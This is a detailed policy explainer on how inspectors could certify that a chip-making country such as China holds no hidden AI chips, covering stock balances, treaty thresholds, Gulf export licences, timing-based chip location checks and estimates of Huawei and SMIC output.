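# Certifying that a country with its own chip fabs has no hidden AI chips

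## What a certificate of no hidden AI chips would claim

AI chips, or accelerators, are data-centre processors built for training and running AI models. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, and the best-known Chinese ones are Huawei's Ascend series. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips at once. No international agreement to limit AI development through control of these chips exists, but many proposals for limiting AI development start with them because they are expensive physical objects that few factories can make. Under these proposals, each party would declare its chips, and inspectors would then check what the chips were doing.

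The parties to any agreement on AI chips would want assurance that nobody was keeping an undeclared stock of them. If a country buys all its chips abroad, inspectors can count them from the sellers' records, which the country does not control. But a country with its own fabs, the factories that turn blank silicon wafers into wafers of finished circuits, controls the records of its own output. China is the most important case. Whether inspectors could certify such a country depends first on exactly what they would be certifying.

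### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip starts as a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines in the fab coat the wafer with thin films, project a circuit pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch the pattern in, and repeat the cycle for each layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits called dies. The smallest feature size on a die depends on the fab's process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a nominal size such as 7 nm or 5 nm. Technicians then test the dies electrically, saw the wafer apart and discard the dies that failed. The share of dies that work is called the yield.

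A working processor die needs fast memory beside it to become an AI chip. In most AI chips this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory companies make in their own fabs by stacking memory dies. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies (one chip may contain several) to the memory stacks. After another round of tests, the finished chip goes onto a board, the board into a server and the server into a data centre. The unit to count therefore changes from wafers to dies to packaged chips to servers. Converting one count into the next requires the yield, which the manufacturer knows but an outsider has to guess.

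Very few companies control the early steps of AI chip production. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain as of late 2025. The paper, which contains a full draft treaty, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processor dies. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5 nm node, which probably only two or three plants can run. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced dies, and two or three companies dominate HBM. The UN Scientific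 Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives the same 90 percent figure for TSMC. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chip production at fewer than 20. The later steps involve far more parties, because many firms assemble servers and anyone with a building and enough electricity can install them.

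All this helps a verifier, but most of it describes a supply chain outside China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic chain that already produces some notable AI chips. That chain may be just as narrow, but its companies answer to the government that inspectors would be checking.

### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors faced this difficulty decades ago, and their vocabulary is useful here. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build weapons with it. The IAEA (2013) explains that its comprehensive safeguards agreements give it both the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. According to IAEA lecture slides, checking correctness supports the claim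 that nobody has diverted declared material, and checking completeness supports the claim that no undeclared material exists.

The second claim, completeness, is much harder to support than the first. An inspector can test correctness by visiting the declared sites and counting what is there, but testing completeness means checking that nothing is hidden anywhere else. The IAEA learned this from Iraq, which ran a clandestine weapons programme while under safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the discovery led its staff to begin a multi-year effort to get better at detecting hidden activities. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) reports that the agency's Board reaffirmed in 1995 that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness.

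In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Withholding the stronger conclusion did not amount to accusing those states of anything. A chip agreement would probably need the same two grades of certificate. Hidden chips would also lack one sign that inspectors can use to find uranium, since a chip in a crate emits no radiation.

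*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, starts from an IAEA framework and applies the distinction to AI. It divides the verifier's work into four checks: whether the declared uses of AI chips happened as described, whether those uses obeyed the rules, whether anyone is running undeclared work in declared data centres, and whether anyone has undeclared clusters of chips. A certificate of no hidden chips covers only the last check. That check still matters because a state set on cheating will exploit whichever check is weakest, and cameras in every declared data centre can't detect forbidden work done elsewhere.

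### The balance

Accountants check a warehouse by comparing the stock that ought to be there with the stock that is. The same sum works for a country's AI chips:

> unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − chips retired or destroyed − chips confirmed by inspectors

Opening stock means all the AI chips and unpackaged dies in the country on the day monitoring starts. It includes dies because they can be packaged into chips later.

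Suppose a country without fabs held 40,000 AI chips on that day and has since imported 60,000, re-exported 2,000 and scrapped 1,000. It should now have 97,000. If inspectors find only 96,500, someone has to account for the other 500.

If the country also has a fab that reports making 400,000 chips, and inspectors find all of them, the unaccounted-for figure is still 500. It would also be 500 if the fab had really made 410,000 chips and someone had removed the extra 10,000 before they were recorded, because a chip can be missing from the balance only if it was recorded in the first place. A small unaccounted-for figure is therefore good evidence that the declaration is correct. It is evidence that the declaration is complete only to the extent that inspectors can determine the opening stock, imports and production independently of the declaring government.

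The MIRI draft would give inspectors records for nearly every term. Within 120 days, each party would hand over a register of its chip clusters, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would still count as working chips until inspectors had certified their destruction, which stops a state from writing off good chips as scrap. Separate rules for chip factories cover new production. The register covers only clusters above a certain size, so chips in smaller sets could lawfully go unregistered and would appear in the remainder along with any hidden chips. Scher and colleagues do not expect very many of these unregistered chips.

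For a country that makes no AI chips, the production term is zero, leaving only the opening stock and later imports to add. Both came from abroad, so sellers in other countries hold records of them. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They argue that even a classified government programme will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Smuggling weakens this argument because sellers' records may identify only the first buyer. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

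The argument weakens much further when the seller is under the same government that is being checked. Huawei's sales records would be a good check on a country that imports Ascend chips, but in China's case they are part of the declaration that needs checking.

### How few is none

A usable certificate has to claim that a country has "fewer than N" hidden AI chips, and the parties have to agree on N. No inspectorate could vouch for a literal claim of "no hidden AI chips", because one forgotten H100 in a university cupboard would make it false. Baker and colleagues also note that verification methods often rely on random sampling and approximation, so small violations can be hard to tell from statistical noise.

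They also have to agree on a unit, since AI chips differ greatly in speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which the MIRI draft defines as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the rating of one H100. A chip with half that speed counts as half an H100-equivalent. The same speed can be expressed as Total Processing Performance by multiplying the trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 for an H100. The balance is best kept as a count of individual chips of each model and converted to H100-equivalents only at the end, because inspectors count chips rather than operations.

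The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than that, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the total in 16 H100s), would have to be in a declared facility if the chips share a site, have fast links between them or work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

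The number comes from the draft's limits on training, which count the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers at about twice its 16-bit rate. At the 8-bit rate, it performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second if software keeps it half busy, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s would then perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that speed, an owner of sixteen undeclared chips would need only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, but about two years to reach 10²⁴.

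The same paper rates how useful various methods would be to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of different sizes. The table gives its ratings for three of them, with the training times that follow from the same assumptions.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity use | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | very useful | very useful | very useful |
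| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | somewhat useful | no rating | very useful |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | no rating | no rating | very useful |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | no rating | no rating | very useful |

The paper's commentary says that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. It is uncertain about sites of around 1,000, and says the search may become quite difficult below 100. The paper uses 16 partly because anything lower looked less and less feasible. Nobody has tested these judgements by hiding clusters and sending people to look for them.

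Satellites and power meters stop being useful below roughly a thousand chips. Below that, the verifier depends on supply-chain records, mandatory reports, inspections prompted by a tip, and whistleblowers. The table rates supply-chain records "very useful" all the way down to 16 chips, whether a country imports its chips or makes them. At sizes where overhead surveillance no longer works, that rating looks too high for a country with its own fabs, for the reason already given about Huawei's books.

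Baker and colleagues set a far higher threshold. They consider AI development "large-scale", and worth verifying, when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They say a much lower threshold would intrude on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware, and would need more precise methods. They add that hundreds of thousands of chips might be a practical threshold, given the size of frontier projects in early 2025. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, almost forty times the total that the MIRI draft would outlaw.

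The thresholds differ mainly because MIRI wants to stop models well short of today's frontier from getting any better, while the RAND-led group wants to oversee the frontier as it moves. The difference has little to do with how well anyone can find chips. Each threshold suits its purpose, but the RAND-style number is more practical for a national certificate because it counts all the chips under one controller, even when they are scattered over many sites. MIRI's threshold applies to each cluster separately, so a country could hold a thousand separate sets of sixteen chips, 16,000 in all, without any set crossing it. The draft forbids pooling or rotating such sets to get round the rule, but a verifier who had never found them could not enforce that. N should therefore be a national total, which is also what a balance sheet produces.

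There are two reasons to set N lower. The first is that a state could combine a small hidden cluster with a small amount of unreported work in its declared data centres. Baker and colleagues point this out and suggest building in a buffer, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the amount that would be worrying overall. The second is that software improves. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for faster chips but not for better software. A certificate of "fewer than 5,000" would therefore provide less assurance every year unless the parties kept revising the figure or, as the MIRI draft proposes, restricted the research that reduces the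 computation needed.

### Why count chips and not search for buildings

In an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on a search for secret data centres instead of the accounts, though a search may seem easier.

Their main reason is distributed training, which means training one model across several sites. A project that needs 100,000 H100s could put 5,000 in each of twenty places. Five thousand H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. By a 2023 estimate, some 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Satellite images might well show such a building without revealing what was inside. Chips also become around 1.6 times as efficient each year, on the figures they cite, so the same computing power gets steadily harder to see. When they wrote, developers had trained large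 models across a few sites and had tried wider dispersal only on a small scale, so this was partly a forecast. But only a severe cost penalty would put a government off. They reckon a state bent on violating the agreement could easily pay 30 percent more to split the run twenty ways.

They also object that searching for buildings is too broad. More than 80 percent of data-centre power in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings run governments' classified networks. Inspectors who got inside would end up looking for AI chips anyway.

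Chips are also easier to track because the supply chain is narrow, with only a handful of fabs. Scher and Thiergart still want construction monitored as a second line of defence, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable against a hostile state. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their work keeps that advice. Their case is persuasive within limits. They write that a state can probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips "if they have the chips to begin with". If the state imports its chips, a verifier can investigate that condition in other countries. For China, it depends on what Chinese fabs have produced.

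## Countries that import all their AI chips: the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are both building very large AI data centres, and neither has a fab that can make AI chips. They buy these chips from American designers, mainly Nvidia, and the American government has usually required a licence for the sale. A verifier could therefore count either country's imports without asking its government for a figure.

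The main local buyers are G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Many of the numbers in announcements about them do not refer to shipped chips.

### Plans, licences and deliveries

Published figures for Humain alone range from 18,000 to 600,000 chips, and the large ones are plans. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of AI chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 from its Blackwell generation. Zawya's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* reports that by that November Humain was planning to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia "AI infrastructure units" within three years and was expanding into the United States as well as building at home. Semafor's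 *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* puts the company's expected need at 400,000 over four years. For the UAE, Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) mentions a preliminary 2025 agreement for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. None of these totals belongs in the balance, because they include chips that are planned but not yet in the country.

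The licences cover far fewer chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department announced that G42 and Humain could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The announcement came on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Humain's licence covers about 6 percent of the 600,000.

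The figure of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s could mean 35,000 AI chips or 70,000. Press reports usually treat a GB300 as a single chip, but it is strictly a module with two AI processors and one general-purpose processor. "The equivalent of" also suggests that the companies may take other models with the same total computing power. A verifier would have to read the licences to settle both points.

The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the approvals and said that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, would monitor compliance. The details are not public. Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* reports that people who discussed the approvals declined to describe the security conditions. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) adds that the UAE's approval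 depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", with safeguards under joint American and Emirati oversight. The verifier gains a good deal if BIS can audit G42's inventory against Nvidia's sales, but gets no independent evidence if "reporting" means that G42 sends BIS its own inventory.

Deliveries have begun in both countries. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the company's first shipment on LinkedIn in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced his country's first on 8 May 2026, as The National reported in *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Neither man gave a quantity. By September, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026), Humain was using Nvidia and AMD systems and Qualcomm accelerators, so counting only Nvidia chips would understate its total.

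In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. About 6,000 of them are Blackwell chips, with installation starting in the last quarter of 2026. The other 21,000 are from the next generation, Vera Rubin. They would follow from mid-2027 and still depend on final agreements.

Public evidence of delivery therefore comes mostly from the buyers' side, which a verifier is supposed to check. Nvidia and the American government hold the independent figures.

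### Following one shipment

If an international inspectorate could see those files, it could trace Humain's batch of 6,000 Blackwell chips, for example, starting with the exporter's licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes applications through an electronic system, and the paper version of the form has one appendix for the items and another for the end users. BIS therefore learns what the exporter wants to ship, and to whom, before anything ships. The exporter supplies the quantity, but much of the description of the end user has to come from the buyer, so an inspector should trust that part less.

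BIS then approves a quantity and an end user. Humain may take fewer chips than its licence allows, but it could have more only under another licence, through a channel that needs no licence, or by breaking the law.

Shipping records provide the actual count. When goods leave the United States under a licence, the exporter files the shipment in the government's Automated Export System. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) estimates that a filing takes about three minutes, and exporters must keep their records for five years. But a server shipped straight from an Asian assembly plant to Riyadh does not pass through the United States, so the inspectorate would also need the seller's invoices and the freight company's documents.

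A government can close that gap. In January 2026 the United States opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that BIS required those chips to pass through an American testing laboratory on the way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The same route would also give a verifier a customs count of the chips.

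Serial numbers let the seller list each chip instead of only giving a total. If Nvidia hands over 6,000 serial numbers and an inspector in Riyadh finds 5,990 of them, the inspectorate knows which ten chips are missing. If one of the ten turns up in another country, the inspectorate can use its serial number to trace it back to Humain.

Labels are easy to forge, so newer chips offer a stronger proof of identity called cryptographic attestation. Each chip signs messages with a secret key, and the manufacturer can confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's monitoring software includes this check for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software also runs on older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but without the check.

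Once Humain has installed the chips, their electricity use provides a rough check on how many there are. The company says the 6,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, or about 2.3 kilowatts each. A hall that never draws close to 14 megawatts probably holds fewer chips than the invoices list. The check is too imprecise to detect a small theft, because 300 missing chips would lower the draw by only about 5 percent, and a change in workload could do the same.

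The last step is to inspect the chips in person. BIS already keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. After an inspection, the verifier has an approved quantity, a shipped quantity, a list of serial numbers and a physical count for the same batch, and Humain has only had to give the inspectors access. Any chips Humain held at the start would need a separate search.

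### Checking that the chips are still there

A chip count made on installation day may be wrong a week later if someone removes a server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assesses checks that could be working within about a year. The table sets out the main methods.

| Method | What it does well | Where it falls short |
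|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Confirms directly that the chips are there | Costs a lot of money and staff time, so it suits high-risk exports |
| Video inspection | Replaces some visits at lower cost | The owner can stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage |
| Timing a chip's replies | Gives a location in near real time at fairly low cost | Shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse |
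| Know-Your-Customer checks | Uncover hidden owners before a sale | Cannot monitor the chips afterwards |
| Comparing the declared use with business records | Exposes a buyer whose stated purpose does not fit its business | Depends on what public records contain |

Only the first three methods help with a count. Avellar suggests combining them, with automatic timing checks for every chip and a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar does not expect even that to be enough. He would have exporters or independent auditors do much of the work, though no scheme for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

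Avellar also proposes that governments use export controls to test methods for future AI agreements. This seems sensible, though the standards differ. An export-control check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive, but a certificate of "fewer than N" hidden chips also needs an estimate of how many chips could get past the check.

The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how "landmark" servers in data centres around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Dubai receives a reply from a chip in Riyadh after 12 milliseconds, the signal took at most 6 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 6 × 200 = 1,200 km from Dubai. A chip in Shanghai, more than 6,000 km away, would need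 at least 60 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal arrive early. If the landmark sends a fresh random number each time and the chip signs it with its secret key, the owner also cannot use a cheap computer in Riyadh to answer for a chip in Shanghai.

GPS is a poor alternative here because its signals often don't get through data-centre walls and an owner can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier IAPS paper, concludes that locating chips by timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to enforce export controls, and that a software-only version looks feasible and relatively cheap.

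Industry and policy specialists told Tang and Tran that early prototypes can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. In the Dubai example, the 1,200 km circle covers much of Iran. Extra landmarks would narrow the area, but chips near a border would still cause false alarms and missed diversions. The specialists therefore saw the method as a way to decide which chips to investigate first, starting with those that stop responding or appear to be in the wrong country.

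Chips that do not reply will probably cause a treaty inspectorate more trouble than imprecise location estimates. A chip does not reply if it is broken, in storage, in a smuggler's crate or on a military network with no outside connection. Inspectors cannot tell these cases apart remotely, so someone has to go and look. If 2 percent of 35,000 chips were silent at any time, inspectors would have 700 to find. Timing also works only for chips on the seller's list, so it can show that a known chip has stayed put but cannot reveal an unrecorded one.

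Nvidia already has a product of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install it on their own servers, and it sends data about the hardware to a service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company had developed a way to estimate a processor's location from this data and from network delays, but that it did not automatically receive locations from every customer. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the program compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power.

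The program covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, a sixth of what Humain alone has talked of deploying. Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement or explained exactly how it will determine where the GPUs are during BIS audits. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties either.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would turn some of these voluntary arrangements into law, but it had not been enacted as of early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, had agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's prospects look good.

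The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. This would not necessarily be the timing method, since the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would also accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to impose it. The text applies to chips when companies export, re-export or transfer them, so it would apparently not cover chips already in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi until someone moved them.

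Rehman claims no legal expertise, but it is hard to dispute the post's criticism that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Serial numbers would stop the owner from showing the same chips at two sites, but not from bringing a chip back for the day of the audit.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia never put it in writing. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, because Nvidia now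 offers it for BIS audits, but it does not show how well such a system would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

### Records kept for another purpose

The United States writes export licences to keep chips away from particular buyers, especially in China. The licensing records can also be used to count the chips in a country, but this is a side effect, and the records can disappear when American policy changes.

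Since July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register has allowed Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive AI chips without a licence. The rule also covers G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Shipments to all these buyers no longer need an application or an approved quantity. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year.

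The United States was rewarding an ally, and the rule cites Emirati help during the American-Israeli campaign against Iran. The UAE's chips had not become easier to count. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that chips might leak to China, as Freifeld reports. A verifier's more basic problem is losing the ceiling on how many chips these buyers can have. Sales and shipping records remain, and Saudi Arabia, which did not get the same treatment, still depends on American approvals. Many other importers never had licences, because BIS enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in places such as China. The two Gulf states have therefore had a better paper trail than a typical importer.

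Re-exports also make the count less reliable. A chip sold to Abu Dhabi may later go legally to a country for which BIS does not enforce the licence requirement, but the original sales record would still place it in the UAE. Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes a proposal by researchers to require companies to notify BIS within a month when more than 100 controlled items abroad change location or owner. The proposal concerns an export category that includes whole servers, so 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips, could still move without notice. An agreement would need a much lower limit, closer to the MIRI draft's rule that a party give notice of every planned transfer. It would also need the receiving country to report the same chips as imports.

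Other parties would also have to trust the United States. The American government does not release information from licence applications without the approval of a senior Commerce Department official. Suppose China suspected that the United States had placed 20,000 undeclared chips with a friendly government in the Gulf. The American licence files would be among the best evidence available, but China would be relying on the government it suspected. China's records of its own production raise the same problem, but it is less severe here because the Taiwanese plants that make Nvidia's dies and the companies that assemble its servers keep their own records. To go undetected, a false American figure would have to agree with all of them. A treaty would have to give inspectors access to all these records.

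Relying on Nvidia's own chip counts still requires trusting Nvidia. Authorities in the United States and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected chip diversion, and the research group C4ADS has linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there, according to Tom's Hardware. He may be right, but Nvidia profits from such sales, so an outside inspector would want to repeat the count.

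### When Huawei is also a supplier

These checks all work only if the verifier knows who the sellers are. American records are useless for chips that no American company designed, and Huawei wants to sell such chips abroad. At Huawei's annual summit in September 2026, its rotating chairman, Wang Tao, said that the company would "offer the world a new option" with its clusters of Ascend chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg report, describes a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. It says that Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, but mentions no deliveries to either country.

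Huawei probably has few chips to export now, because it cannot make enough for its customers at home. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight supplies of components. One Chinese developer, DeepSeek, plans to install at least 160,000 of those chips at a single data centre in Inner Mongolia. Export sales may therefore stay small for some time. But exporting 5,000 chips would barely reduce Huawei's domestic supply, and that many undeclared chips could cause a country to fail certification if its certificate allows only a few thousand.

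If a country bought 30,000 chips from Nvidia and 5,000 from Huawei, inspectors working from American records would expect 30,000, find 30,000 and report no discrepancy. They would discover the Huawei chips only if the buyer declared them, if they came across them during a visit, or if China handed over Huawei's export records.

China would presumably be a party to the agreement and could be obliged to hand those records over. Inspectors could then use them for Egypt as they use Nvidia's for Saudi Arabia, with the same weakness that the seller's government might understate its sales to a friendly country. But Huawei's records would be harder to cross-check. Nvidia's sales have to agree with the accounts of manufacturers in Taiwan, whereas Huawei depends increasingly on suppliers inside China. Inspectors would need to know how many chips Huawei had made to test whether it had left 5,000 exported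 chips out of its books. Egypt's certificate could therefore be no more reliable than the estimate of China's output, even though Egypt has no fabs.

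## Estimating China's AI chip output from outside

Analysts outside China regularly estimate how many AI chips the country makes, mostly to judge whether American export controls are working. They have no access to the factories, so they multiply a chain of quantities:

> finished chips = wafers given to AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of packaged chips that work. Outsiders can calculate the number of dies per wafer with simple geometry, but they have to estimate every other factor.

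### Working the formula

For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area S, the usual approximation is:

> dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that are incomplete because they cross the wafer's round edge.

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. For a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 70,686 ÷ 665 = 106 and the second is 942 ÷ 36.5 = 26, which leaves 80 candidate dies. The hardware site 3DTested suggests that the dies made in China are probably closer to 700 mm² each, which would leave 76.

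Many of the 80 dies will not work, because a tiny flaw can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random, with an average of D per square millimetre, the share of dies of area A with no flaws is e^(−DA). In Epoch AI's illustration, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, the same flaw density would leave only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies working. At 665 mm², about 18 percent would work.

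Suppose the die yield for the 910C is between 20 and 50 percent. At 20 percent, a wafer provides 16 working dies, or eight pairs. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent, so eight pairs make 6.4 finished chips. At a 50 percent die yield, the same wafer provides 40 working dies and 16 finished chips.

Its successor, the Ascend 950, also has two dies, but Huawei shrank them to about 400 mm² each, probably to improve the yield. The table applies the same two defect densities to both chips.

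| Chip and case | Candidate dies per wafer | Die yield | Working dies | Finished chips per wafer | Chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, low | 80 | 20% | 16 | 6.4 | 770,000 |
| Ascend 910C, high | 80 | 50% | 40 | 16 | 1.9 million |
| Ascend 950, low | 143 | 38% | 54 | 22 | 2.6 million |
| Ascend 950, high | 143 | 66% | 94 | 38 | 4.5 million |

An analyst who knew the exact number of wafers could therefore still be wrong about the number of chips by a factor of six. Chipmakers can also sell some flawed dies as slower chips by switching off the damaged parts, so Huawei partly decides which dies count as working.

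### Who makes the dies

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, makes nearly all the advanced dies that China produces. Its N+2 process reached volume production in 2023 and belongs to the 7 nm class (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on its next process, N+3, which sources classify differently. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts N+3 in the 7 nm class, while Epoch AI calls it 7 nm in one passage and equivalent to 5–7 nm in another.

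The disagreement is mostly about labels, since node sizes are only nominal and transistor density is more informative. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips, and expects SMIC's N+4 to be about 20 percent denser. Parties could dispute whether a treaty rule for "5 nm and below" covered N+3, so a limit on density would be safer.

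Estimates of SMIC's capacity also differ. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal put China's advanced output in 2025 at only about 30,000 wafers a month, according to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. The gap may partly reflect a comparison of a year's average with a December figure. But the Tom's Hardware article also gives only 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for everything at 22 nm and below,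 a much broader class.

Such figures are weak. The OECD's database of chip factories relies on commercial data that, by its own account, consist largely of "educated guesses", for which a confidence interval would be meaningless. The OECD says these data probably understate China's capacity because reporting there is late and incomplete. They also give the most a fab could process in a month, which may be more than it did process. The OECD counts in 200 mm equivalents, so each 300 mm wafer appears as 2.25 wafers. Using its count in the formula without converting it back to 300 mm wafers would more than double the estimated output.

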